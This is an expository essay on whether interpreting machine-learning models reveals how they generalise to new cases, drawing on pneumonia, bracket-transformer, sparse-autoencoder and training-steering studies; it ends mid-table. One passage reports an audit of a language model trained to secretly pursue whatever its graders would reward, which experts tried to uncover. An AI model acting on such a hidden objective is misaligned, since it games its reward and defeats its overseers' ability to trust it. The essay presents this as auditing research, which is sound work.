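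These theorems assume that the agent is competent across the whole range of changes or goals, but a buyer would want to find out whether it is. Zech and colleagues' pneumonia network did badly in Indiana, so the theorem about changed environments gives no assurance that it contains a causal model of pneumonia. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows how demanding the assumption about goals is. If an imperfect agent chooses each action from its current state and goal alone, then for any standard short of complete failure, there is some complex goal on which it falls below that standard.

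Lu and colleagues therefore recover the model one piece at a time, wherever the agent performs well. For *p* = 0.3, δ = 0.05 and 20-step goals, their limit on the error is 0.04, compared with 0.15 from the earlier formula. But their procedure for certifying a piece takes the true probability as an input, so somebody must already know the right answer for that piece. More encouragingly, in an experiment by Richens and colleagues in a small simulated environment, the agents failed completely at some goals, but the recovered models still had a low average error.

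Even a successfully recovered model may not give readers what they need. An observer recovers the model by asking what the agent would do in situations the observer specifies, so the questions will not cover a change that nobody has thought of. The recovered model also describes the agent's environment, not its aims, so a CoinRun agent could have an excellent model of every level and still run past the coin. Richens and colleagues add that their proof shows only that the agent's behaviour encodes a model, not that the agent uses it to plan.

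The recovered model can also be hard to read. An environment with 20 states and five actions, the size they used, already has 2,000 transition probabilities. Richens and Everitt suggest that people can always extract an interpretable causal model from a sufficiently capable and robust controller. But their theorem assumes that the variables are given, and for an X-ray network somebody would first have to identify them.

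### Must the reader still imagine the cases?

"Asthma lowers the risk" alarms only readers who realise that a hospital might send an asthmatic patient home. If readers have to imagine the harmful case anyway, reading the model seems no more useful than writing a test.

But recognising a problem is easier than thinking of it unprompted. The researchers did not have to suspect asthma in advance, because they could see it in the rule, and they could ask doctors who knew that asthma was dangerous. A single graph also covers many patients. Of the 46 facts in the pneumonia records, 28 are not continuous, and those alone can combine in at least 268 million ways. A doctor who reads the asthma graph checks what asthma contributes to the prediction for every combination that includes it, apart from any effects in the graphs for pairs.

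Reading a model can also reveal gaps in the data. The heart rate graph had an odd shape, which led Caruana and colleagues to discover that no patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120. Whoever compiled the records had apparently entered normal rates as 0. The model's line across that range was therefore not based on any recorded rates, and the test split could not expose this because its records also had normal rates entered as 0. If a hospital entered normal heart rates as measured, it would be giving the model values from a range it had never been trained on.

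The check depends on the reader knowing what a graph should look like. In the age graph, the risk of death jumped at 67 and again at 86. Caruana and colleagues suggested that retirement might explain the first jump, through changes in health insurance or activity, but they couldn't tell whether the second was real.

A reader also has to notice what the model leaves out. Intensive care was not one of the 46 variables, so the doctors had to supply that part of the explanation. In Futoma and colleagues' story about two hospitals, the infection model depended on an antibiotic policy that applied to every patient at the first hospital. No graph would have shown the policy, because it never varied. To find it, a reader would have to ask what all the patients had in common, which is nearly as hard as imagining a hospital that does things differently.

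A model's size can also make it hard to interpret. Caruana and colleagues trained a second model to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. It had 4,456 terms, which would take more than 74 hours to read at a minute each. The researchers picked three patients and showed the six terms that added most to each one's risk. That may be useful to a doctor treating one of those patients, but it brings back the original difficulty, since somebody has to pick the patients. Lipton argues that linear models, rule lists and decision trees are not interpretable by nature, and that a large one may be less transparent than a small neural network.

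The premise about checking a model against outside knowledge is therefore most plausible for a short model with variables its reader understands. Even then, experiments are needed to find out whether readers catch the errors.

### Does a readable model cost accuracy?

A hospital might accept that reading helps and still prefer a more accurate model that nobody can read. Caruana and colleagues write that people often have to trade accuracy for intelligibility. Rudin calls it a myth that this trade-off is necessary, especially for tables of meaningful variables. Caruana and colleagues' own AUC scores mostly support Rudin:

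| Model | Can a person read its parts? | Death from pneumonia | Return to hospital within 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Yes | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Additive model | Yes | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| Additive model with pairs | Yes | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |
| Random forest (many decision trees) | No | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| Boosted trees | No | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |

The comparison doesn't include a neural network, but Caruana reports that the additive model was as accurate as the best networks from the 1990s. Rudin describes an even simpler model, a list of three rules based on age, sex and number of previous offences. It predicted new arrests in a Florida county about as well as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors.

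Rudin explains that a finite dataset usually permits many different models of nearly equal accuracy. If this set of models is large and varied enough, it will probably contain one that people can read. D'Amour and colleagues called this situation underspecification, but it is also an opportunity to choose a readable model. When a test doesn't distinguish between two models, a hospital loses little by choosing the one it can read. That choice doesn't by itself make the model generalise better. The readable models also learned the asthma pattern, and they were safer only because someone read them and could correct it.

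The evidence is weaker for images. Rudin describes networks that classify a bird by comparing parts of its picture with parts of training pictures, such as the head of a typical clay-coloured sparrow. These networks were about as accurate as the ordinary networks they came from. A person can see which parts the network matched, but the measure of similarity it learned is harder to inspect. Rudin's examples don't cover general-purpose language models, which have no table of named variables and are useful because they can handle almost any text.

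Rudin also objects to post-hoc explanations of opaque models. An explanation that agrees with the model in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and a user can't tell which ones. An open scope makes this worse, because people can measure agreement only on the cases they have. An explanation that matched a classifier on NIH X-rays might not match it on X-rays from Hanoi, so the explanation's scope is uncertain too.

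### Is evidence of reliability enough?

In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London argues against demanding explanations from medical AI, citing treatments such as aspirin, which doctors prescribed for decades before anyone understood how it worked. Where causes are poorly understood, as they often are in medicine, showing that a method works can matter more than explaining why. Maya Krishnan argues in *Against Interpretability* (2020) that people usually want interpretability as a means to something else, such as avoiding discrimination, and can often pursue that aim directly. In *The Allure of Simplicity* (2023), Thomas Grote questions whether simple models offer health care as much as their supporters expect.

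A simple model can even mislead its readers, because they may take its weights or graphs for facts about the world. Lipton notes that a linear model may associate flu vaccination with a higher or a lower risk of flu, depending on whether it also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. Caruana and colleagues warn that their graphs show correlations, and that adding or removing variables would change some of them. A reader who took the weight on vaccination for the effect of the vaccine might try to correct a model that was already predicting well.

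Defenders of interpretability can reply that a system is always reliable over some scope. The pneumonia network was reliable for patients who received the usual care, but this was no evidence that it would be reliable for asthmatic patients at home. London accepts part of this, since he wants to limit medical AI to tasks on which tests have shown it to be accurate. But someone still has to decide whether a new use is the same task, and "predicting death from pneumonia" describes both the insurer's use and the hospital's.

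The reply is correct, but it also applies to reading. A hospital that relies on doctors to spot dangerous graphs needs to know how often they succeed and how often they raise false alarms. Any study of that will use particular doctors and particular models, so its results will have a scope too. Reading the graphs adds a second source of evidence, which may miss different problems than the test data does, but the hospital still has to extrapolate.

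Interpretability can be most useful before there is evidence that a model is reliable. The researchers of the 1990s wanted to run a clinical trial, which would have given them the kind of evidence London asks for, but they thought the neural network was too dangerous to include because they didn't know what it had learned. Being able to read a model helped them decide whether it was safe to test in a trial.

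There is often a safer way to collect evidence about a model's performance in a new setting than relying on its outputs. Stanford could run an X-ray classifier for a month without showing doctors the results, and would learn far more about its accuracy there than by interpreting the model. The case for interpreting the model is stronger when nobody can test it without risking harm, or when its first serious mistake would be irreversible.

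### Letting people's judgement decide how to generalise

With an interpretable model, people check the rule after the machine has learned it. In *Learning the prior* (2020), Paul Christiano proposed using human judgement earlier, and Beth Barnes explained the idea the following year under the name "imitative generalisation". It is meant for situations where people have labels for one set of cases and need answers for a different set. In ordinary training, the network's inductive bias determines how the labels are extended to the new cases. Imitative generalisation aims to use people's sense of what is plausible instead.

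The method has three steps:

1. Search for a hypothesis, written so that people can understand it, that they find plausible and that helps them predict the known labels.
2. Give people the hypothesis and ask them to answer a sample of the new cases.
3. Train a network to imitate those answers, and use it on the remaining new cases.

The search looks for the hypothesis *z* with the highest score:

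$$\log P_H(z) + \sum_i \log P_H(y_i \mid x_i, z)$$

$P_H(z)$ is how plausible people find the hypothesis before seeing the labels. $P_H(y_i \mid x_i, z)$ is the probability they would assign to the correct label $y_i$ for case $x_i$ if they believed the hypothesis. The network in the last step learns from a random sample of the new cases, so it only has to generalise in-distribution. People use the hypothesis to do the harder step, generalising from the old cases to the new ones.

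Barnes illustrates this with a training set of dog photographs in which all the huskies are standing on snow. "Huskies look like wolves" and "huskies are the dogs on snow" might fit the labels equally well, but people find the first far more plausible, so they would label a husky on grass correctly.

Similarly, two hypotheses could fit the pneumonia records equally well. One is that asthma protects people from pneumonia, and the other is that asthmatic patients survive because they get faster and more intensive care. Doctors would favour the second, and would infer from it that an asthmatic patient is in danger at home. If they found the second hypothesis 1,000 times as plausible as the first, it would start with a lead of about 6.9 in the score.

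That lead is small, because the rival hypothesis would overcome it by giving, on average, just 0.07% more probability to each outcome recorded for the 9,847 patients in the training data. A sensible hypothesis therefore has to predict the data almost as well as any that exploits their quirks. In practice it would need to explain those quirks, such as which patients hospitals treat first, so that people could tell which patterns to carry over.

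Nobody has worked out how to do this for a large model. A text that allowed an amateur to choose moves as well as KataGo would need to contain much of what KataGo's network has learned, and would probably be far too long to read. Christiano and Barnes suggest that people could use AI assistants to examine a huge hypothesis piece by piece, or listen to AI systems debate its weak points. Nobody knows whether people could judge the whole hypothesis correctly that way. Replacing part of the text with a neural network would make it shorter, but someone would have to interpret that network.

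The search is also difficult. Each candidate hypothesis must be scored using human judgements about thousands of cases, so in practice another model would have to predict those judgements. A powerful search might then find a hypothesis that exploits that model's mistakes, or one that persuades people without being true. And if people's sense of what is plausible is wrong about the new cases, the method will reproduce their error.

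## Does looking inside a model reveal how it will treat new cases?

The argument for readable models when the scope is open rests on the assumption that people can learn something about untested cases by looking inside a model. Researchers can check this assumption by studying a model's internals on familiar inputs only, predicting how it will treat unfamiliar ones, and then running it on those to test the predictions.

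### Two rules for brackets

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) ran this check on 270 small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* Each transformer read a string of up to 40 round brackets and answered yes or no. Under the counting rule, the answer is yes if the string has as many closing brackets as opening ones. The nesting rule also requires that closing brackets never outnumber opening ones at any point when the string is read from the left.

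The training strings were all ones on which the two rules agree:

| String | Counting rule | Nesting rule | Strings of this kind in training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `(())()` | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| `())))(` | No | No | Yes |
| `())(()` | Yes | No | No |

The counting rule accepts the last string because it has three brackets of each kind, but the nesting rule rejects it because the third bracket is a closing one with no earlier opening bracket to match. The training data didn't favour either rule, just as CoinRun's training levels didn't favour the coin over the end of the level as the goal.

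The 270 models differed in number of layers (one, two or three), width, strength of weight decay (a penalty on large parameters), random starting values and order of training data. All of them got at least 99% of familiar strings right, but their answers differed on 1,000 strings where the counting and nesting rules give different answers. Of the 66 models that followed the counting rule on all of these strings, 61 had one layer. The 28 models that followed the nesting rule at least 90% of the time all had two or three layers.

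On new strings, another 18 single-layer models used a cruder rule and accepted any string that began with an opening bracket. They can't have used this rule on familiar strings, because it is right on only about 75% of them, so no test on familiar strings would have revealed it. Li and colleagues think the rule was left over from an early stage of training, and that the models had learned to override it on familiar strings but not on new ones.

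### Predicting the rule from attention

A transformer gathers information from different parts of its input through components called attention heads. Each head gives every earlier position a weight, and the weights add up to 1. These models produced their answer at a marker after the last bracket, so the researchers looked at the weights each head gave to the brackets from that marker.

A bracket is a violation if, by that point in the string, more brackets have closed than opened. In `())(()`, only the third bracket is a violation. Some heads gave every violation in a string more weight than every other bracket, or gave every violation less. Li and colleagues called a head hierarchical if it did this on at least 80% of the familiar strings that contained both violations and other brackets. Some familiar strings contain violations, but only when the answer is no under both rules, so a model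 could ignore violations and still get every training string right.

The researchers predicted that a model with a hierarchical head would follow the nesting rule on new strings. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head rejected most of the new strings, as the rule requires. The researchers detected a hierarchical head in 68% of all the models that behaved this way.

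Li and colleagues also tested several predictors on models that were not used to fit them. They scored each predictor by its AUC, here the chance of ranking a nesting model above one of another kind. A predictor that checked for hierarchical heads scored 0.85. One that used only the number of layers, the width and the weight decay scored 0.95, so someone with good records of similar models had no need to look inside. But when the test models had a combination of depth and weight decay that was missing from the fitting data, the predictor based on these settings fell to 0.54, close to guessing, while the one based on heads still scored 0.73.

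### Heads that suppress the rule they predict

If a head tracks violations, we might guess that the model uses it to apply the nesting rule. To test this, Li and colleagues forced every head to give equal weight to all earlier positions and left the rest of the model unchanged.

The effect of flattening attention depended on which of two kinds of hierarchical head a model had. Violation-detecting heads always give violations more weight. Sign-matching heads do this only if the string has more closing brackets than opening ones, and otherwise favour the brackets that are not violations. Flattening the attention of models with violation-detecting heads made them follow the nesting rule less often on new strings, as expected. Models with sign-matching heads followed the rule more often after flattening, so their attention had been making them follow it less, even though that attention predicts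 that a model will follow the rule.

One possible reason is that every new string has equal numbers of the two brackets. A sign-matching head therefore gives more weight to the brackets that obey the nesting rule, and less to the evidence that the string breaks it. It is also unclear why such heads appear in models that mostly follow the nesting rule. Li and colleagues suggest that the heads may be a by-product of learning the rule, or may work properly on familiar strings and malfunction on new ones. They compare their method to genetics, where researchers can link red hair to how people respond to painkillers without showing that one causes the other.

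This result comes from sorting the heads by what they did on the new strings. When the researchers instead sorted them by what they did on familiar strings, flattening attention tended to make models of both kinds worse at the nesting rule. A quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar strings consistently favoured violations on the new ones. Someone with only the familiar strings could therefore have predicted a model's rule fairly well, but not which heads would help it follow that rule.

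Flattening all the attention lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, but it could raise or lower accuracy on new strings a great deal. The two effects were only weakly correlated (0.24). The loss on familiar strings may be small partly because a head with equal weights still averages over the string. This average gives the share of opening brackets, which is enough to classify every familiar string. Li and colleagues suggest that models also contain backup routes that make up for the loss on familiar data but become unreliable elsewhere. Engineers often disable a component to judge whether it matters. Doing so here on familiar data alone would have made attention patterns seem unimportant.

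A second experiment used 79 larger transformers that turned English statements into questions. In training, the first auxiliary verb was always the one that belonged at the front, as in "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait". For "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", a model that had learned to move the first auxiliary would wrongly begin its question with "Doesn't". The researchers looked for attention heads that picked out the main clause's auxiliary on familiar sentences. Of the models with such a head, 76% mostly chose the right verb on new sentences. The published figures imply that about two thirds of all 79 models did so, so having such a head is a fairly weak sign that a model will choose correctly. Disabling these heads made almost no difference to the models' choices.

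### Transplanting part of a computation

The bracket experiment predicted which of two known rules a whole model would follow, but users more often want to know whether they can trust a particular answer. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, try to predict this from a language model's internals. Their main method, counterfactual simulation, assumes that a model which consistently gets a task right has a systematic way of doing it. If the model works the same way on a new prompt, its answer is probably right.

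Suppose the task is to name the country that a city is in. The method then has five steps:

1. Write down a simple causal account of the task. Here the city determines the country, and the country determines the output.
2. Find where the model represents the country. Run it on two familiar prompts, one about Lyon and one about Osaka, and copy part of the internal activity from the Osaka run into the Lyon run. If that part holds the country, the model should now answer "Japan" to the prompt about Lyon. A search over thousands of such pairs finds the part for which this works best.
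3. Run the model on the new prompt, note its answer, and copy out the same part.
4. Insert the copied part into runs on several familiar prompts that the model gets right, without changing anything else in them.
5. Count how often the model now gives the same answer that it gave to the new prompt.

With *k* familiar prompts $b_1, \dots, b_k$, the score for a new prompt *x* is

$$s(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathbb{1}\big[\text{answer to } b_i \text{ with the part from } x \;=\; \text{answer to } x\big]$$

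where each term is 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they don't. If the model answered "Japan" because it had represented the country as Japan, the transplant should lead to "Japan" in the other runs too. If the answer came from something else in the prompt, such as an example that happened to mention Japan, the transplant will usually fail. Nobody has to know the correct answer to the new prompt to calculate the score.

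Huang and colleagues used five tasks. Besides naming countries, the model had to pick out the name that a sentence did not repeat, judge whether a price fell within a range, answer multiple-choice exam questions, and obey an instruction not to discuss Harry Potter. The researchers then changed the prompts in ten ways that left the correct method unchanged but caused more mistakes. For instance, they added typos, changed the currency symbol, relabelled options A and B as "Alfa" and "Bravo", or inserted an extra option reading "The correct answer is A".

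The comparison used AUC-ROC (often shortened to AUC), which here measures how well a method ranks correct answers above wrong ones. Counterfactual simulation did best in eight of the ten altered settings, and its average AUC-ROC was 13.84% higher than that of earlier methods. Those methods used either the model's confidence (the probability it gave its own output) or probes. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property from a network's internal activity, in this case whether the answer is right.

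The advantage grew with the size of the shift. In one test, every example in the prompt came from a single country. On ordinary prompts the model was right 90% of the time.

| Country in the examples | Model's accuracy | AUC of confidence | AUC of counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnam | 89% | 0.933 | 0.932 |
| Panama | 78% | 0.792 | 0.934 |
| Suriname | 72% | 0.739 | 0.931 |

Many internal features predicted whether the model would answer familiar prompts correctly, but few still did so on altered prompts, and those were generally the features that affected its answers. This seems to conflict with the bracket experiment, where heads that hindered the nesting rule still predicted it. But Li and colleagues compared many models trained on the same data, so a by-product of learning the nesting rule could appear in whichever models learned the rule. Huang and colleagues compared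 many prompts within one model, and changing the prompt can easily separate a by-product from what it usually accompanies.

Counterfactual simulation needs someone to supply the causal account in the first step. On the exam questions, the account covered how the model selects an option but not the law or algebra behind it, and counterfactual simulation did little better than confidence. It also assumes that the process a model uses successfully on familiar prompts is right for the new one. A pneumonia model that reliably treated asthma as a sign of low risk could get a high score for an asthmatic patient whom a hospital was about to send home. The score can help detect when a model has departed from its usual process, but not when that process has become dangerous.

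### When a simplified version stops matching

Few networks can be interpreted directly, so researchers usually simplify them first, for example by keeping only the few directions along which the internal activity varies most. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) turned such simplifications into working models and compared them with the originals.

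The original models were two-layer transformers that predicted the next bracket in strings with 20 types of bracket, nested at most ten deep. When predicting closing brackets far from their opening brackets, they were perfect on familiar arrangements, nearly perfect on new arrangements and about 75% accurate on strings with deeper nesting. The researchers then simplified the models by reducing the second layer's attention to its four main directions. The simplified model made almost the same predictions as the original on familiar arrangements, but its predictions differed considerably on new ones. Anyone who relied on it would have underestimated how well the original generalised.

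Another simplification, which made the attention head attend only to the bracket with the highest weight, had the opposite fault. It matched the original model on familiar and new arrangements but did slightly better on deeper nesting. An engineer who tested it only on new arrangements would have thought it safe to use for any kind of new string.

Friedman and colleagues found that the first failure occurred because the simplification lost fine distinctions that the original network needed for harder strings. It kept coarser information, such as whether a bracket's depth was odd or even, which is enough for most familiar strings. A feature may account for very little of a network's internal activity on familiar data and still be essential on new data.

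The team found the same pattern in larger networks trained to predict the next character of Java programs. Simplified versions agreed with the originals less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. The gap was largest when the researchers simplified just one attention head, which helped to copy names from earlier in the program. The model then agreed with the original on 75% of repeated names in Java, but on as few as 61% in another language. The team saw no such gap for Java programs with deeper nesting.

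The gaps might shrink if researchers included some of the new data when deciding what to keep, but they can do that only for inputs they expect.

### Labels with a scope of their own

When researchers find a real component of a network, they still have to name it, and the name is a prediction about inputs they have not seen. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, give a made-up example about translation into Spanish. In the training data, every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. A neuron, one of the network's basic units, responds to these people and leads the system to choose masculine words. "Doctor" and "male" describe the neuron's behaviour equally well on this data, much as "green" and "grue" describe emeralds. If "doctor" is the right label, the system will use masculine words for a doctor who is a woman, but if "male" is right,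 the neuron gives no reason to expect this.

A label sometimes carries over surprisingly well to new kinds of input. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) studied Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized model, with a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that re-expresses a model's internal activity as a combination of a few "features" chosen from a very large set. The researchers trained the autoencoder only on text, but a feature that responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge also responded to photographs of it.

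Other labels don't hold on new kinds of input. Lee and colleagues describe a case in which researchers used a model's activity on chats to identify a feature for refusing requests, but the finding did not hold on ordinary web text. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, reports a related problem with steering vectors, which are directions that researchers add to a model's internal activity to make it, say, less eager to agree with the user. A vector derived from one dataset often works less well on related tasks, which suggests that it captured something more superficial than its name implies.

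Post-hoc explanations can also fail to show what a model depends on. In *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained image classifiers to rely on planted clues, such as a tag in the picture or a blurred background. They then tested whether heat maps of influential pixels, scores for human concepts, or lists of influential training images would reveal the clue to someone who did not know what to look for. None was effective for this, and they did especially badly on the blur. The heat maps could also suggest that a model relied on a clue when it did not. A hospital that suspects the metal token in its X-rays can check whether the heat maps highlight it, but it is much less likely to discover a clue that nobody suspects.

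### Do people notice the mistakes?

A readable model helps only if its readers notice its flaws. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) tested this in experiments with 3,800 participants, who estimated New York apartment prices with the help of a linear model. The model used either two or eight facts about each apartment. Some participants could see the weight it gave each fact, while others saw only its predictions.

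People who saw the weights of the two-fact model were better at working out what it would predict, but they did not follow its advice more closely. People who could see a model's weights were worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, which occurred on unusual apartments, such as one with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The researchers think the extra information may have overloaded them.

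Caruana's doctors, by contrast, reviewed a whole model before anyone used it, and they knew far more about pneumonia than most people know about New York apartments. The apartment study therefore provides little evidence about how well experts would do at that kind of review. It does give some reason to doubt that users will catch more mistakes in individual cases simply because they can see a readable model.

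*Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) examined whether explanations help people predict a model's output on new inputs, which is closer to the question of scope. The study tested five explanation methods on text and tabular data, and found clear evidence of a benefit in only two cases. People's ratings of an explanation did not indicate how much it had helped them, so developers can't judge whether an explanation helps by asking users if they like it.

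In a more recent test, reported in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to do whatever it believed its automated graders would reward, including things that its training had never rewarded. Four teams of experts then investigated the model without knowing about this objective. Three teams discovered it, using sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and prompting. The fourth team, which could only prompt the model, failed. This is encouraging for people who want access to more than a model's answers. But the successful teams had access to both the model's internals and its training data, so their success can't be attributed to interpretability alone.

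Researchers have also begun to use AI agents for these investigations. Barez and colleagues report that current tools for reading a model's internals have not clearly helped these agents do better than they do by testing behaviour alone. That may change as the tools or the agents improve, but for now it is a reason not to assume that looking at the internals will add much to asking the model good questions.

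### Judging an interpretation by what it predicts

Several papers from 2026 propose judging interpretations partly by whether they predict something new. Lee and colleagues ask that a claim about a model's internals be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. They rate four families of methods (sparse autoencoders, probes, attention patterns, and models that reason through concepts chosen by experts) and find that none meets all three standards. They rate attention patterns as failing all three, which looks too harsh given the bracket experiment. Attention patterns made good predictions there, although it took hundreds of models to show this.

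Barez and colleagues recommend reporting five things about any interpretation: whether it reflects what the model computes, how much of the behaviour it covers, how stable it is, whether interventions confirm it, and whether people can understand it. In *Position*, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) want researchers to start predicting earlier, by forecasting what a training run will produce. They point out that most studies of internal mechanisms examine a single model, so it is usually unknown whether the same mechanism would appear after training with a different random seed.

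Predictions make it possible to show that an interpretation is wrong. For example, someone who claims that a neuron detects doctors can be asked to predict how it will respond to a sentence about a woman who is a doctor. But a correct prediction does not prove that anyone has understood the model. The best predictor in the first round of bracket tests used only three training settings and no information about any model's internals. An interpretation should therefore have to predict more accurately than the best method available without it.

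In *Beyond Accuracy*, Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026) show why that comparison matters. They trained two copies of a small language model to turn English requests into database queries. A request might ask for the "url" in the "safekeeping copy", when the database calls these "website" and "backup". One copy of the model saw a description of the database with each training request. The other did not, but it still got 93.5% of the names right on test requests without any description, presumably by learning which synonyms usually go together.

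The researchers then checked the internals of both copies on 100 pairs of prompts. They tested whether the answer depended on the column name in the description, whether restoring one layer's activity restored the answer, and whether the same layer worked across examples. The copy trained with descriptions passed on 76% of the pairs and the other on 59%. Habibi and colleagues conclude that the checks reveal a weakness that accuracy does not show. But a pass rate of 59% is high for a model that is supposed to lack the mechanism. The two copies also differed much more on an ordinary test. When both received descriptions, the one trained with them wrote 94.0% of the queries exactly right, and the other wrote 10.4% exactly right.

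*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest that judges methods by their predictions. Entrants receive an olympiad-level mathematics problem that a model has solved, and must predict whether it will still succeed on altered versions, for example with different numbers. Before the contest, the organisers tried two simple methods on a model with eight billion parameters, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. A probe of the model's internal activity was right 58% of the time, give or take about 8 points, so it was barely better than guessing. A method based on signs of the model's confidence as it reasoned was right 69% of the time, give or take about 10 points.

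The organisers keep 30 problems private, which makes it harder for entrants to tune their methods to the test. Even so, an interpretation that predicts a model's behaviour on these altered olympiad problems may not predict it under other kinds of change.

### From small models to large ones

The clearest successes come from very small models. The bracket transformers had between 53,000 and 153,000 parameters, and the question-forming models had about 19 million. Huang and colleagues worked mainly with a model of eight billion parameters, which is much closer in size to the models people use but still much smaller than the leading ones. They also tried the method on a 13-billion-parameter model, though only with familiar prompts, and lacked the computing power to run it on one with 70 billion.

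More computing power would not remove all the obstacles. Li and colleagues could trust their sign of the nesting rule because they had tested hundreds of similar models on new strings. A developer with one flagship model has no comparable set of models. The researchers also knew both candidate rules in advance, whereas nobody has a complete list of the rules a large language model might have learned from its training data. Li and colleagues add that single attention heads probably matter less in larger models, which would make such signs harder to find.

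Templeton and colleagues studied Claude 3 Sonnet, a model that people were already using. They extracted up to 34 million features, including some related to deception and to security holes in code, and showed that turning features up or down could change the model's output. But they did not test whether the features could predict its behaviour on new kinds of input, and they said they had no rigorous way to check whether the features captured the model's computations. Their autoencoders accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the activity of one middle layer, leaving up to 35% unexplained. In the small transformers that Friedman and colleagues studied, what the simplification left out made little difference on familiar strings but a large difference on new ones. Nobody has shown whether the same is true of what the autoencoders missed.

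A company could get closer to the bracket experiment by fine-tuning one large model many times with different seeds and data, which costs far less than training many large models from scratch. It could then look for internal signs that distinguish the copies that behave well in some new situation from those that don't, though only for situations it had already thought of.

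## Can interpretability tools choose what a model generalises?

If researchers could see which lessons a model was about to take from its data, they might be able to keep some and drop others without listing the cases where each should apply. Thomas McGrath proposes this in *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, a February 2026 essay from Goodfire. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has a commercial interest in the idea. It had just raised $150 million at a $1.25 billion valuation, according to *Don't Fight Backprop*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution.

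McGrath points out that developers have usually either accepted any program that gives the right outputs for the training inputs or written the program by hand. McGrath uses the term "intentional design" for an option in between, where a developer would specify more than the inputs and outputs but less than the whole program. With it, the designer of CoinRun might keep "get the coin" and drop "go to the end" without building any levels where the two goals differ.

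### Splitting a lesson into parts

Goodfire gives the example of a text in which a model does simple arithmetic while talking like a pirate. Ordinary training on many such texts improves the model's arithmetic and also teaches it to talk like a pirate all the time, with no way to get one effect without the other.

Training works by following a gradient, which shows how the loss would change if each number in the network rose slightly. Goodfire splits the gradient using the features that a sparse autoencoder finds in the model's internal activity. Each feature has a direction and a label, such as "pirate speech". For a text of *T* tokens, feature *k* gets the score

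$$s_k = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} z_{t,k}\,(v_k \cdot g_t)$$

where $z_{t,k}$ is how active the feature is at token *t*, $v_k$ is its direction, and $g_t$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's activity there. If the pirate feature has an activity of 2 at some token and the product $v_k \cdot g_t$ is −0.3, that token contributes −0.6. A negative score means that strengthening the feature would lower the loss, so training will tend to strengthen it.

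The scores for the pirate text also showed that training would have strengthened features for encouraging language and for phrases that begin with "So", which have little to do with arithmetic or pirates.

If the features were labelled, a user could write "I wish you would stop talking like a pirate", and software could find the matching ones. McGrath also imagines a language model that reviews every training example in this way and uses a written constitution to decide what to keep.

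### Why deleting one part fails

The simplest approach would be to remove the part of the gradient that promotes pirate speech and train on the rest. Goodfire reports that this eventually fails, because pirate speech still lowers the loss and the model learns to produce it another way.

A toy model shows why. Suppose the strength of a model's pirate speech is *p* = *a* + 0.1*b*, where *a* is the labelled pirate feature and *b* is an unlabelled feature that slightly increases pirate speech. Both start at 0. The target on the training texts is *p* = 1, so the loss is (1 − *p*)². Ordinary training mostly raises *a*. If an engineer deletes the gradient for *a*, training can still raise *b*, so *p* still approaches 1, but about 100 times more slowly.

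Suppose instead that the engineer adds 1 to *p* during training. The loss is then already zero, so training does not raise either *a* or *b*. When the engineer removes the addition after training, the pirate speech disappears too. Preventive steering tries to do this in a real network by adding the unwanted direction to the model's internal activity while it trains. Inoculation prompting does something similar with an instruction.

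Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, a paper from Goodfire, give a common account of such methods. Suppose training maximises a reward *r* for each answer *y* to a prompt *x*, with a penalty of strength β for drifting from the original model $\pi_0$. The best possible trained model is then

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

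If the reward is the sum of an arithmetic part and a pirate-speech part, the exponential is the product of two factors, one for each part. An engineer can cancel the pirate factor by subtracting a pirate score from the reward (reward shaping), which leaves the arithmetic factor. This works cleanly only if the two parts are independent.

Concept ablation fine-tuning, introduced by Casademunt, Juang and colleagues in 2025, removes a concept's representation from the model during training, as Bhalla and colleagues describe it. In the toy model, that would hold *a* at 0 but leave *b* free to rise, so how well the method works should depend on how weak the remaining routes are and how long training lasts. Bhalla and colleagues note that most earlier tests of such methods, including those of concept ablation fine-tuning, used small datasets with deliberately planted patterns.

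### Removing gender from a job classifier

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, tried selecting features in a classifier that had already learned to rely on gender instead of profession. They had trained it to distinguish professors from nurses using short biographies, but all the professors were men and all the nurses were women, so the labels matched gender and profession equally well.

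The classifier used a language model with 70 million parameters. The researchers first found the features that most affected its answers on the training biographies. There were 67 of them. They then read examples of text that activated each feature and judged 55 to be irrelevant to someone's profession, such as features that promoted words associated with women. They switched those 55 off and tested the classifier on equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses:

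| Classifier | Answers matching profession | Answers matching gender | Accuracy on the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
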